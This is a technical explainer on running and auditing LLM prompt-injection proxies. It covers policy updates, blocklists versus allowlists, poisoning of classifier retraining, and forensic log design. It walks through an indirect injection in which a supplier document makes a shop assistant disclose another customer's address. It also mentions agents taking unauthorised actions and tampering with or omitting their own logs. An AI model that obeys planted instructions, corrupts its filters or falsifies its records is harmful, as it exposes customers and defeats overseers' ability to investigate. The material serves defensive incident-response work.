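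The held-out examples come in three sets: a "golden" set of clear cases that the policy must keep getting right, an adversarial set of attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a production set from live traffic. A draft policy has to meet Uber's thresholds on all three. A policy that blocked everything would stop every attack but fail the golden set.

The golden set guards against regressions. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) defines a regression as an update that makes the policy wrong about a case it used to get right. The paper compares five methods that update a policy automatically from feedback. The updates broke between 3.8% and 12.7% of previously correct decisions, and the researchers' own method, which explicitly penalises regressions, broke the fewest. Their system also rejects any update that contains a conflict, where two rules apply to the same event and give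 opposite decisions. Uber looks for overlaps between its allowed and blocked lists to catch such conflicts.

A person then reviews the draft, and Uber runs it in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic. If it does well, Uber enforces it on a limited share of traffic before making it the active policy. Every stage uses the same snapshot, so the policy that goes live is the one the team tested. If something goes wrong, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot, which doesn't require new software because policies are configuration files.

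*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a false alarm caught in shadow mode. The system checks the quality of an AI agent's output and is not a security proxy, but the error is typical. On its first day in shadow mode, a rule against repetitive boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. Under enforcement, the false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers corrected the rule that day, and it raised no alarms in the next 26 days. This is good evidence that the correction stopped the false alarms, but little evidence that the rule can detect real boilerplate, since a rule that could never fire would produce the same result.

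PayPal uses shadow mode for new usage limits too. Sasidharan and colleagues explain that a limit enforced without this step counts usage from earlier in the same period, so it can block people immediately.

Shadow mode can't test the new policy's response check on prompts that the active policy blocks, because the model never answers them. It also can't show how users would react to a block, for example whether they would rephrase the question or give up.

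### Why disagreement is not an error rate

In shadow mode, a team can easily count how often the new policy and the active one disagree, but Pal and colleagues warn that this count only identifies cases to investigate. In the earlier example, the active policy blocks 90 of the 100 attacks and 99 benign messages, or 189 of 10,000 messages in total. If the new policy allows 50 of those 189 and blocks 10 messages that the active one allows, the policies disagree on 60 messages, or 0.6%.

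| Policy | Attacks caught | Benign messages blocked | Total blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| New, if the 50 were benign and the 10 were attacks | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| New, if the 50 were attacks and the 10 were benign | 40 | 109 | 149 |

The 0.6% disagreement rate doesn't show whether the new policy is better or worse than the old one. Agreement can also be misleading, because both policies may miss the same attack.

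To find out which messages were really attacks, Uber gives a stronger judge model each message and the agent's intended role, but withholds the proxy's decision so that it can't influence the judge. Uber then has the cases where the judge and the proxy disagree adjudicated independently, along with a sample of those where they agree.

### Blocklists and allowlists

Pal and colleagues compared blocklists, which describe what the proxy should stop, with allowlists, which describe what the application is for. Their test covered four fictional assistants, for office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. It contained 1,004 benign messages and 996 that the proxy should block. About half of those 996 were attacks, and the rest were out of scope, such as a harmless restaurant booking sent to the banking assistant.

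| What the judge received | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope caught | False blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Blocklist only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| First allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist failed on out-of-scope requests because it mainly listed attacks, and nobody can list every request outside a banking assistant's purpose. Its weaker result on attacks and higher rate of false blocks are stronger evidence against it.

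Adding the blocklist to the allowlist stopped 27 more of the 996 unwanted messages but caused 46 more false blocks. Pal and colleagues conclude that the blocklist isn't worth adding. The trade-off would be much worse in ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 messages were unwanted, the blocklist would stop about 3 more of them and block about 450 more benign ones. A bank might still use it if a single successful attack could empty an account, since adding it cut the share of attacks that got through from 3.0% to 0.8%.

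However, the test favours allowlists because the researchers labelled every message using the same allowlist they gave the judge. It therefore measures how well the judge follows the list, not whether the list matches what real customers need. If the list omitted a legitimate kind of request, the test would count blocking it as correct. Refining the list on errors from the test could also have inflated the score, but the refined list was 96.0% accurate on examples that weren't used to refine it, close to the 95.9% in the main test.

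The comparison also leaves out indirect injection. Uber's judge examines the user's request and the final answer but none of the tool calls or retrieved documents in between. The results therefore don't cover an instruction hidden in a supplier's product page unless it leads to an answer that breaks the policy.

Blocklists need updates to catch new attacks, and allowlists need them so the proxy doesn't block new kinds of legitimate requests. If the shop starts selling gift cards and nobody updates the allowlist, the proxy may refuse every question about gift card balances. Uber drafts its first allowlist by having a language model read the agent's code and product requirements, then adds legitimate requests that turn up in shadow mode. Product changes are among the events that prompt Uber to revise the list.

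In production, Pal and colleagues report false blocks below 1% and false allows below 2% across various agents, but they don't say how many reviewed messages they used to calculate these rates. Both rates are lower than the refined allowlist's in the test (3.6% and 4.7%), which is plausible because the test included many deliberately difficult cases. A 1% false-block rate would still mean 10,000 blocked requests per million benign ones.

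Uber accepted some missed attacks to keep false blocks this low. The model it chose for its judge approved 99% to 100% of benign requests but also 15% of a set of generic attacks. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, approved only 7% of the attacks but blocked 7% to 15% of benign requests.

### Emergency rules and durable fixes

Careful testing takes time that a team may not have during an attack. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the response into three stages. In the first hour, the team contains the damage by blocking known bad inputs, switching on content filters or restricting access. Within 24 hours, it extends the protection to related variants. Over the following days and weeks, it fixes the source of the problem, for example by updating the classifier or adjusting the model. Microsoft calls for a watch period after each stage because a model's output varies,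 so a single successful test is weak evidence that a fix works.

The rule against "ignore" and "previous" would be reasonable in the first hour, but Microsoft describes such lists as triage tools, not durable solutions. At 10,000 benign messages a day, a rule with 1% false positives blocks about 300 customer messages if the shop removes it after three days, and about 36,500 if it stays for a year. The shop should therefore give each emergency rule an owner and an expiry date when adding it, so that old rules and their false blocks don't accumulate.

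Requiring evidence for new rules also delays emergency rules. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, a new rule takes effect only when the estimated median of its error rate is below 5%. That requires 13 supporting examples if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. This standard is sensible for a permanent rule, but a shop under attack can't wait for 13 successful attacks. It could exempt an emergency rule from the standard for a few days, then apply the standard before making the rule permanent.

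The team also needs to know when a rule is in force. PayPal's gateway reports the saved version of a policy separately from the enforced version, so an administrator can see whether a change has gone live. If a running gateway fails to load the new version, it keeps using the last version that worked.

### How often to update, and whether to automate it

Few companies publish how often they update their filters. Pal and colleagues list events that trigger a revision, such as a new feature, a new attack or a confirmed error, but give no timetable. Piet and colleagues retrained weekly, but only in an experiment. The best production figures come from Sangfor, where Ming and colleagues automated most of the retraining. An update for one new threat now takes 16 to 24 hours instead of 40 to 90, including about two hours of human work. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of the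 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

Faster updates did not increase false blocks. The old filter had a 67% false-positive rate on the role-play jailbreak style. After an update for that style, the rate was 1.7%, and detection hardly changed. Each update trains the filter on both harmful and benign examples in the same style, so it can't succeed by flagging the style alone. Including easy examples also helped. In a test on gambling requests, the false-positive rate was 8.8% after training only on examples that were difficult for the old filter, compared with 1.5% when the training set also included some easy ones.

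Sangfor's system automatically releases a new version if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below the previous version's on any earlier threat. Small losses could therefore add up to a large one over several updates, though this did not happen in the six that Ming and colleagues describe. F1 on the first threat was 96.7 right after its update and 96.2 five updates later, and the average on six general benchmarks rose from 85 to 87. A more cautious operator could also compare every version with the best earlier result.

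Automatic retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the filter. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that an attacker who planted 1% of a jailbreak classifier's training data could make it flag up to 100% of harmless messages with a chosen feature, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks. An attacker could therefore make a shop's filter block its customers. *Rapid Poison* tested a retraining framework that it reports Anthropic uses in production, but did not test Anthropic's own system.

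Simpler updates, such as resetting a probe's threshold, carry a similar risk. In Shire and Kim's study of probes, an attacker who controlled 1% of the stored benign prompts used to reset the threshold could shift it so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A team should protect those prompts as carefully as it protects the policy.

Sangfor has a person confirm that the threat is real at the start of each update, partly to make poisoning harder. Uber limits how many examples can come from one source and never changes an active policy automatically. Nguyen and colleagues tested their evidence requirement by corrupting 10% of the feedback on prompt injections. Their system still reached an F1 of 83, compared with 86 on clean feedback in the same mixed test. Random errors are easier to withstand than examples chosen by an attacker, so the result doesn't show that skipping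 human review is safe.

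## What an incident investigator needs in the filter's log

To write a good rule against an attack, a team needs to know what the attack was. That depends on the forensic record, the stored data from which an investigator can establish what happened in an interaction. An adequate record answers six questions:

1. Who acted, and through which application or agent?
2. What did the model receive?
3. What did it return?
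4. What did the proxy decide, and why?
5. What did the tools then do?
6. Who else was affected?

### Performance metrics and compliance logs

Performance metrics summarize traffic. A chart might show that the online shop's proxy blocked 1.9% of yesterday's messages and added a typical delay of 60 milliseconds. This helps staff notice a fault, but it doesn't identify individual conversations.

A compliance audit log comes closer because it covers individual events. According to Microsoft's documentation, the log for Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office software, includes the user, the time, the files and emails that Copilot accessed, the model version, and flags for suspected jailbreaks and injections. It lists each prompt and response by an identifier, without the text. Investigators have to get the text from separate tools, according to TechInformed's account of a playbook that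 Microsoft published in June 2026. In the playbook, a jailbreak flag marks a possible attack, not a confirmed one. Without the text, an investigator can't tell whether a flagged user was attempting a jailbreak or, like the security trainer in the earlier example, asking about one.

An audit log can also have gaps that nobody notices. In July 2025, an employee of the security training company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging the access. Microsoft fixed the fault that August but said it had no plans to tell customers, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. An investigator who used such a log to find out who had read a leaked file might have cleared the person responsible.

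### Successful attacks are in the allowed traffic

A log that records only blocked requests omits the cases investigators most need, which are the attacks that got past the proxy and reached the model. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, such a log would contain none of the 10 attacks that the proxy missed.

Blocked requests are still useful evidence. An attacker may fail several times before getting through, and the failed attempts may show which account was involved and what the attacker wanted. A conversation can also cause harm before it is blocked. For example, if the proxy blocks only the assistant's final answer, a tool may already have issued a refund.

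The shop needs to keep records of all allowed traffic, at least until it has had time to notice an incident, despite the cost and the privacy problems. A random 1% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the 10 missed attacks. A sample like that is good for estimating how often the filter fails, but an investigator needs one particular conversation. Keeping only the highest-scoring allowed messages could also leave out the attack, because the missed attacks in Biswas's tests mostly scored far below the threshold.

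### Why replay cannot replace the stored output

A team could save space by storing only prompts and rerunning them after an incident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines replay as re-running or re-evaluating a decision on the same recorded inputs. Replay works for signature rules and unchanged classifiers, so an investigator with the exact text and the old policy can recalculate a missing score.

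Language models are less consistent. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Both models are old and small, but some reasoning models ignore the temperature setting altogether. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites DeepSeek's documentation on this point. It also reports sending the same prompt to DeepSeek's R1 twice at temperature zero and getting reasoning that differed in length by about 13%.

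An incident may therefore not recur when an investigator replays it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, mention an attempt to reproduce an unauthorised action by an AI agent in a simulated bank. They ran the case twice unchanged and twice with an input removed. The action didn't recur in any of the four runs, so they couldn't tell whether the input had mattered. An investigator with only the replays might have concluded that the action had never happened.

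*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that an auditor who replays a request and gets a different answer can't tell whether the cause is random sampling, a changed model version or a changed input. Retrieved documents and tool results may also have changed since the incident. The investigator therefore needs the original output.

Replay is more useful for testing a suspected cause. If the assistant disclosed a file in 30 of 100 runs with a suspicious document and in none of 100 runs without it, that would be strong evidence that the document caused the disclosure.

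### Three published field lists

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, lists twelve attributes in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The table compares them with the firewall fields in Gaikwad's draft, including the draft's minimum fields for all systems, and with the telemetry that Pal and colleagues describe at Uber.

| Field | CoSAI | Gaikwad's draft | Uber |
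|---|---|---|---|
| User identity | Yes | No | No, only the agent's |
| Session or trace identifier | Yes | Request identifier only | Not listed |
| Prompt and response text | Yes | No | Not in routine metrics |
| Retrieved documents | Yes | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes | No | No |
| Model version | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Proxy's decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy version | No | No, only which policy matched | Yes |
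| Proxy's score | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Threshold | No | No | Not listed |
| Timeout | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Bypass of the check | No | No | Not listed |

Gaikwad's list is for measuring performance and Uber's is for monitoring a live service, so it is reasonable that both omit evidence only an investigator would need. Gaikwad's draft also includes trace identifiers and tool calls, but in a separate list for systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

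CoSAI's omissions are more surprising because its list is meant for incident response. The framework suggests that investigators ask whether anyone bypassed a guardrail, yet none of the twelve attributes covers what the guardrail decided. The list includes a confidence score, but this is the model's confidence in its own answer. CoSAI presents the attributes as "some of" the essential ones, and elsewhere mentions guardrail events as a type of telemetry without specifying their fields.

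Gaikwad's matched-policy field is useful after a block, but it would be empty for an attack that matched no policy. In that case, the investigator needs the policy version to find out which rules the proxy applied. Uber stores this version, which is especially important because its LLM judge returns only "allow" or "block", without a written reason. Uber also keeps a minimised or redacted sample of conversation text for debugging, so the text of a particular incident may be missing.

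### A minimum record

Combining the lists and filling their gaps gives a minimum record for each interaction:

| Part of the record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Identity | The user, the application, and the agent acting for the user |
| Identifiers and times | The session, a trace identifier shared by all steps of one request, and the time of each step |
| Content | Prompts and responses, each before and after redaction, including the developer's instructions |
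| Retrieved documents | The source, version and text of each document that entered the prompt |
| Tool calls | The call the model proposed, the call the application ran, and the result |
| Model | The version and settings |
| Check | The policy version, score, threshold and decision, for each direction |
| Exceptions | Any timeout, error or bypass, and whether the proxy then let the text through |

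The proxy can't fill in all of this alone. The application has to supply the user's identity, the source of each document and what each tool did, and attach the same trace identifier to them.

Identity is harder to establish when an agent acts for someone else. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that ordinary audit logs and traces can't, in general, show afterwards which actions an agent took under a particular grant of authority. The application therefore has to record the grant behind each action when the agent takes it.

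The document entry should record what entered the prompt. If the shop's help centre holds 5,000 articles and the application retrieved two, the entry should list those two. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) follows the same principle.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) distinguishes the action a model proposed from the command that ran and the changes that followed. Its log also includes any human approval but omits the model's written reasoning, partly because the form of that reasoning varies between providers and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

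An empty field can mean that a policy withheld the evidence or that the system never captured it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends distinguishing the two. If the shop deliberately removes customers' addresses from its logs, it should mark the field as removed rather than leave it blank.

Separate fields also make searches more precise. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and looked for the guardrail check that applied to it. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. The researchers chose the queries themselves and compared their system with a plain text log, so the advantage over a mature logging product would probably be smaller.

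An agent's own account of its actions is weaker evidence than an independent record. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of several agents, describes the central problem as suspects producing the record. One remedy is to check the agent's report against separate records of its tool calls, commands and file changes, as *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* does. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a study of the agent OpenClaw, treats logged tool calls that are missing from the session transcript as possible signs of tampering. A proxy's copy of the traffic can be useful for such comparisons because the agent didn't write it.

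### Reconstructing a disclosure

Suppose a customer tells the shop that its assistant has shown him a stranger's address. With the full record, an investigator can reconstruct the conversation:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Customer 2081 asks how long a kettle's guarantee lasts. |
| 10:02:12 | The application retrieves version 3 of a supplier's document, which contains a planted instruction to look up another customer's file. |
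| 10:02:12 | The proxy gives the prompt a score of 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50 in policy version 42, and allows it. |
| 10:02:14 | The model asks for customer 1177's file, and the application retrieves it. |
| 10:02:15 | The proxy masks a card number in the file and allows the second prompt. |
| 10:02:17 | The model answers the question about the guarantee and adds customer 1177's name, address and phone number. |
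| 10:02:19 | The outbound check times out after two seconds, and the proxy fails open, so the customer receives the unchecked answer. |

The customer asked an ordinary question, and the instruction came from the supplier's document. The proxy's inbound check missed the instruction, and its outbound check never finished.

The investigator then finds 14 other conversations that included version 3 of the document. In two of them, the assistant also retrieved a stranger's file. The outbound check blocked one answer, but the other reached a customer. The shop therefore has to warn only the two people whose details it disclosed, rather than everyone in its database.

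The document contained an instruction to perform exactly this lookup, the customer hadn't asked for it, and the same thing happened in two other conversations. This suggests that the document caused the lookup, though the order of events doesn't prove it. The investigator could test the explanation further with repeated replays.

### Removing one field at a time

The next table shows what the investigator could no longer establish from the record if one field were missing and the rest were intact.

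| Missing field | Question without an answer |
|---|---|
| User identity | Who received customer 1177's details? |
| Session and trace identifiers | Which of the conversations at 10:02 led to the lookup? |
| Content before redaction | What did the proxy mask, and was it really a card number? |
| Content after redaction | Did the card number reach the model's provider? |
| Model's answer | Which details did customer 2081 see? |
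| Document source and version | Who supplied the instruction, and which other conversations included it? |
| Tool execution | Did the application only read the file, or did it also change it? |
| Model version | Is the model that followed the instruction still in use? |
| Policy version | Which rules did the proxy apply, and has an update since fixed the problem? |
| Score | Would a slightly lower threshold have stopped the prompt? |
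| Threshold | Was a score of 0.31 low enough to pass? |
| Decision | Did the proxy allow the prompt, or did the application ignore a block? |
| Timeout | Did the outbound check miss the disclosure, or did it never finish? |

Other records can sometimes fill a gap. If the shop keeps every old policy, for example, the version number is enough to look up the threshold.

Some missing log entries are worse than others because they can lead the investigator to the wrong cause. If the log omits the timeout, the shop might assume that the outbound classifier had classified the answer as harmless, and spend weeks retraining it when the real problem was a slow server. If the log omits the document's source, the planted instruction appears only as text in the same prompt as the customer's question, and the shop might blame customer 2081 for an attack he knew nothing about.

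### What a stored hash can reveal

A shop that doesn't want to keep customers' messages might store a hash of each one instead. A hash is a short, fixed-length code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. In general, nobody can work out the text from the code alone.

An investigator can use a hash to check whether a known text matches the logged prompt, but can't recover an unknown prompt from it. Suppose the shop stored only a hash of the supplier's document. If the supplier still has three old versions, the investigator can hash each of them and find the one that matches. But if the supplier has deleted the planted version, the investigator can't use the hash to find out what it contained.

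The shop should hash each document separately so that an investigator can later confirm that a prompt contained a known document. A hash of the whole prompt also depends on the customer's question and the developer's instructions, so the investigator would have to reproduce all of these exactly to get a match.

An ordinary hash protects short, predictable data poorly, even though it makes a long unknown prompt unrecoverable. A ten-digit phone number, for example, has only ten billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and find the match.

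*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the log holds mostly identifiers, labels and hashes, and a separate store holds the full content. An investigator can then check that the content matches the log, if someone has kept it.

### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

Hashes can also expose changes to the log itself. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 100, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 101.

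Bindschaedler and colleagues' system adds two more protections. It groups log entries into batches of 100 and combines their hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the batch (a Merkle tree). It then publishes a code derived from each batch on a public blockchain, a step called anchoring, without sending any log content outside the operator's systems.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each kind of change. The table shows how often each version of the system detected the tampering.

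| Change | Chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later entry held its hash. A more serious problem is that someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it from any point and recalculate every later hash, leaving no internal errors. Only a comparison with something outside that person's control can expose the rewrite.

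These protections require little time, storage or money. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that anchoring 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network would cost $2.30. Most organisations wouldn't need the blockchain, since the researchers consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits. They recommend public anchoring for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party to keep the evidence.

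A hash chain can't prove that the log is complete, because an action that never passes through the recorder leaves no entry to protect. For example, a hash chain would have preserved Copilot's incomplete audit log without exposing the missing file accesses.

The hash chain also cannot prove that an entry is true. An attacker who takes over the server at 10:00 can write a false entry at 10:01 that fits the chain. The chain protects only what the system wrote before the takeover. If the log holds hashes while the content is in a separate store, losing that store leaves proof that an event occurred but no way to recover its details.

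### Language models as investigators

Investigators can use language models to read long logs. CoSAI recommends them for summarising evidence, but also warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools. The record of a prompt injection may well contain the injection itself, so a model that reads the record is exposed to the same attack as the original assistant.

Yun and colleagues tested a different problem, whether a model's conclusions follow from the evidence it has. They took 64 cases from logs of AI agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill that contained an account number, then sent money to that account. It cited its source as "in-3", a label for one of its inputs. The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three questions about each case:

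- Did the user's request contain the account number or other value in question?
- Which earlier records contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

To answer the last question, a model may need a table that links labels such as "in-3" to particular records. Without it, the bill is a plausible guess that the evidence doesn't establish, so the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient.

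The researchers ran two experiments with 512 readings each, one of which compared logs with and without the linking table. The results below are for the 28 cases in which the answer depended on the table.

| Model | Linking table | Supported answers | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Luna | Missing | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Luna | Present | 21 | 0 | 5 |
| Sonnet | Missing | 0 | 2 | 26 |
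| Sonnet | Present | 24 | 0 | 4 |

Without the table, Sonnet gave an unsupported answer in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those answers happened to match the full record. Luna's guesses matched in 12 of 21. An evaluation that checked only correctness would have counted the matching guesses as successes. In a real investigation, nobody has the full record to check against, so an investigator can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

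Asking a second model for confirmation doesn't solve this. In 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same answer, which was correct but unsupported. Adding the agent's own explanation to the tool log didn't help them find records either. In the other experiment, it cut Luna's score on the question about earlier records from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

Even with the table, each model answered the citation question wrongly in 15 of the 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes, with or without the table. Investigators should therefore use ordinary software to check such links, even if they use a language model to find promising ones.

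The study covers one simulated bank, and the researchers deliberately removed the linking tables, so it doesn't show how often real logs lack them. It also included no human investigators, who might guess less readily. Stronger models may guess less too, but they still can't verify a link that wasn't stored. If the shop's assistant cites "document 2" as its reason for opening customer 1177's file, the shop needs a saved list showing that "document 2" in that conversation was version 3 of the supplier's document.

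## Why the needed records are often not kept

An investigator can use a list of retrieved documents only if the company saved it at the time. Apart from faults in the logging itself, a record may be missing for four main reasons: nobody turned on content recording, the request never passed through the proxy, the company chose not to keep the text for privacy reasons, or the record expired before anyone discovered the incident. An investigator searching the log finds nothing in each case, but the remedies differ. Turning on content recording takes minutes, whereas a decision to protect customers' privacy may be correct and need no remedy.

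### Content capture is often off by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines standard formats for the data that software sends to monitoring systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to language models and by default leaves out the developer's instructions, the prompts and the responses. Operators have to opt in to record these, as well as what a tool received and returned and which documents a search retrieved. If they don't, they get data such as the model's name, the amount of text in and out, any error and the name of each tool.

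The default record of the disclosure of customer 1177's details would show that the assistant had run the tool that opens customer files, but not whose file the tool opened, what the supplier's document contained or what customer 2081 read.

OpenTelemetry gives sensible reasons for this default. The text is often sensitive and large, storing it costs money, regulations may restrict that storage, and the staff who monitor performance shouldn't necessarily be able to read customers' messages. The conventions are still in development, so the default may change.

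Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers call models, can log every prompt and response. This logging is off until the customer enables it, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, although another AWS guide, Bhatnagar's *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*, calls it a best practice. The table compares Bedrock's defaults with those of Microsoft's audit log.

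| Record | On by default? | Prompts and responses | Filter's decision | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Yes, without content | Only if the operator opts in | No separate field | Depends on the operator's storage |
| AWS's invocation log | No | Yes, once the log is on | No separate field | Until the customer deletes the logging configuration |
| Microsoft's audit log | Yes for Microsoft's AI products, if the customer uses auditing; extra billing for others | Identifiers only | Flags for suspected jailbreaks and injections | 180 days for other companies' AI applications |

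Turning on AWS's log would not give the shop everything it needs. The entries lack the filter's decision, and they identify the caller by account or role, which would be the shop's own application for every customer. Callers can add tags, so the shop should use one for its session identifier.

Each AWS log entry holds up to 100 KB of the request and 100 KB of the response. AWS can store anything larger only in Amazon S3, its file storage service, so an organization that sent its logs elsewhere and never set up S3 would lack the text of its longest prompts. Those prompts are likely to include the most retrieved documents, which could contain an indirect injection.

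### Traffic that never reaches the recorder

Bedrock's invocation logging covers calls sent to one AWS endpoint, the address to which an application sends its requests. It currently misses calls to other endpoints, including one that accepts some of the same kinds of request. If a developer moved the shop's assistant to that endpoint, Bedrock would stop logging the assistant's calls even if the logging settings stayed the same.

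An employee who runs a model on a laptop may send no requests over the network. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined three popular programs for running models locally: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. Murtuza recovered readable prompt histories, so the evidence may still exist on the laptop. However, an investigator needs the device and the legal right to search it, and the study assumed that the user had not encrypted the disk or shredded files.

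Employees may also use other companies' chatbots in a browser. Microsoft's audit log can record some of this use, but only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing.

The shop can look for calls that bypass its proxy by comparing the proxy's log with the model provider's. Every call in the provider's log should match an entry in the proxy's. If the provider recorded 10,000 calls yesterday and 400 have no match, some application is probably calling the model directly. The comparison can't reveal calls that are in neither log, such as those to a model running on a laptop.

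### Logs that omit what they should contain

Records can also be missing when logging is on. Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log omitted some file accesses that the product documentation said it would cover. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Copilot produced an empty log entry after certain requests. Users could cause the omission deliberately, but Zack Korman, the Pistachio employee who reported it, first found it by chance while testing another product.

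Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the fault about a year earlier. An older gap affected Copilot's meeting records. According to Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions*, the field for accessed files stayed empty in those records until an update in March 2024.

Microsoft rated Korman's finding "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August 2025. It did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability, and told Korman that customers didn't need to install anything. That reasoning is weak for a logging fault, because the fix may complete new records, but customers still need to know that their old ones may have gaps. Korman argues that most customers' logs are probably wrong, which is plausible given how easily the fault occurred, but offers no count of missing entries.

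*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test after the fix. The author made the kind of request that had caused the omission, and the new audit record listed the files. This is good evidence that the fix worked that day, though it was only one test.

A second case shows why one test isn't enough. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in late August 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged: changes to an agent's login requirement, changes to its conversation logging, sharing it with other users and publishing a new version. Microsoft fixed logging for all four by early October, but in November Datadog found that it had become unreliable again for the first two.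 In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

Those two events matter most to an investigator who finds a gap in the logged conversations. If the log can miss someone turning off logging, the investigator can't tell whether an attacker caused the gap. Conversations with users who haven't logged in produce no Copilot interaction record, so an agent that doesn't require login leaves even less evidence.

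Datadog sells security monitoring, but any customer can use its test. The researchers carried out each documented action, waited 24 hours and searched for the matching record. The shop could do the same with its proxy every month and after every software update. For example, it could send a harmless test message that should trigger a block, another that should pass, and a request that opens a test customer's file.

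### The privacy case against keeping prompts

Some companies, such as Uber, deliberately keep little conversation text. Microsoft's incident responders acknowledge that minimal logging, limited retention and anonymised inputs leave them with less evidence of what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated a system. They advise companies to resolve this trade-off before an incident, when there is no time pressure.

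Privacy is a strong reason to keep fewer records. Murtuza notes that chat logs often contain medical, financial or confidential business information from people who thought the conversation was private. A customer might explain a late return by describing an operation, and an employee might paste in a password while asking for help. Nearly all of these people have done nothing wrong; in the earlier example, 9,900 of the 10,000 messages were benign.

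A full log can also undo the proxy's redaction. If the log stores each message before redaction, the shop ends up with every masked card number in one place. The log also stores tool results, so it gradually becomes a second copy of the customer database, perhaps with looser access rules. A thief who got the log would have customers' records, card numbers and private remarks without breaking into three systems.

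Records can also create legal risks, since a company with more complete records may have to hand over more in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros describes the law firm Redgrave's concern that if a record lists the files Copilot opened for an employee, the other side could demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly while searching.

The best reply is that customers also benefit from the evidence. In the disclosure case, the shop needed a full record to work out which two people to warn. This is a good reason to keep some evidence, but not to keep every message in readable form for years.

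### What each safeguard costs an investigation

When full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests storing redacted text, or a hash with the time, user and model. Redacted text is more useful than a hash because an investigator can still read most of an unknown attack. But if the log replaces every address with the word "address", the investigator can see that the assistant disclosed one but can't tell whether it was customer 2081's own or customer 1177's.

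The shop can avoid much of this loss by replacing each value with a code calculated from the value and a secret key. The same address then always gets the same code, so the investigator can match the address in the answer to the one in customer 1177's file without reading either. The shop must protect the key, because a thief who had it could test likely addresses and phone numbers against the codes. Redaction can also hide the best lead, such as an attacker's email address in a planted instruction. Detection of personal data is imperfect, so some will remain in the log.

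Encrypting the content and storing it separately preserves more evidence. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping content in external storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the monitoring record. The investigator loses nothing if the reference, the content and the key all survive. The main drawback is delay, since someone may have to approve the decryption during an emergency, and searching every conversation for a suspicious phrase would mean decrypting them all. The shop should therefore leave document names and versions unencrypted, so that an investigator can find the other 14 conversations that included the supplier's document without opening any messages.

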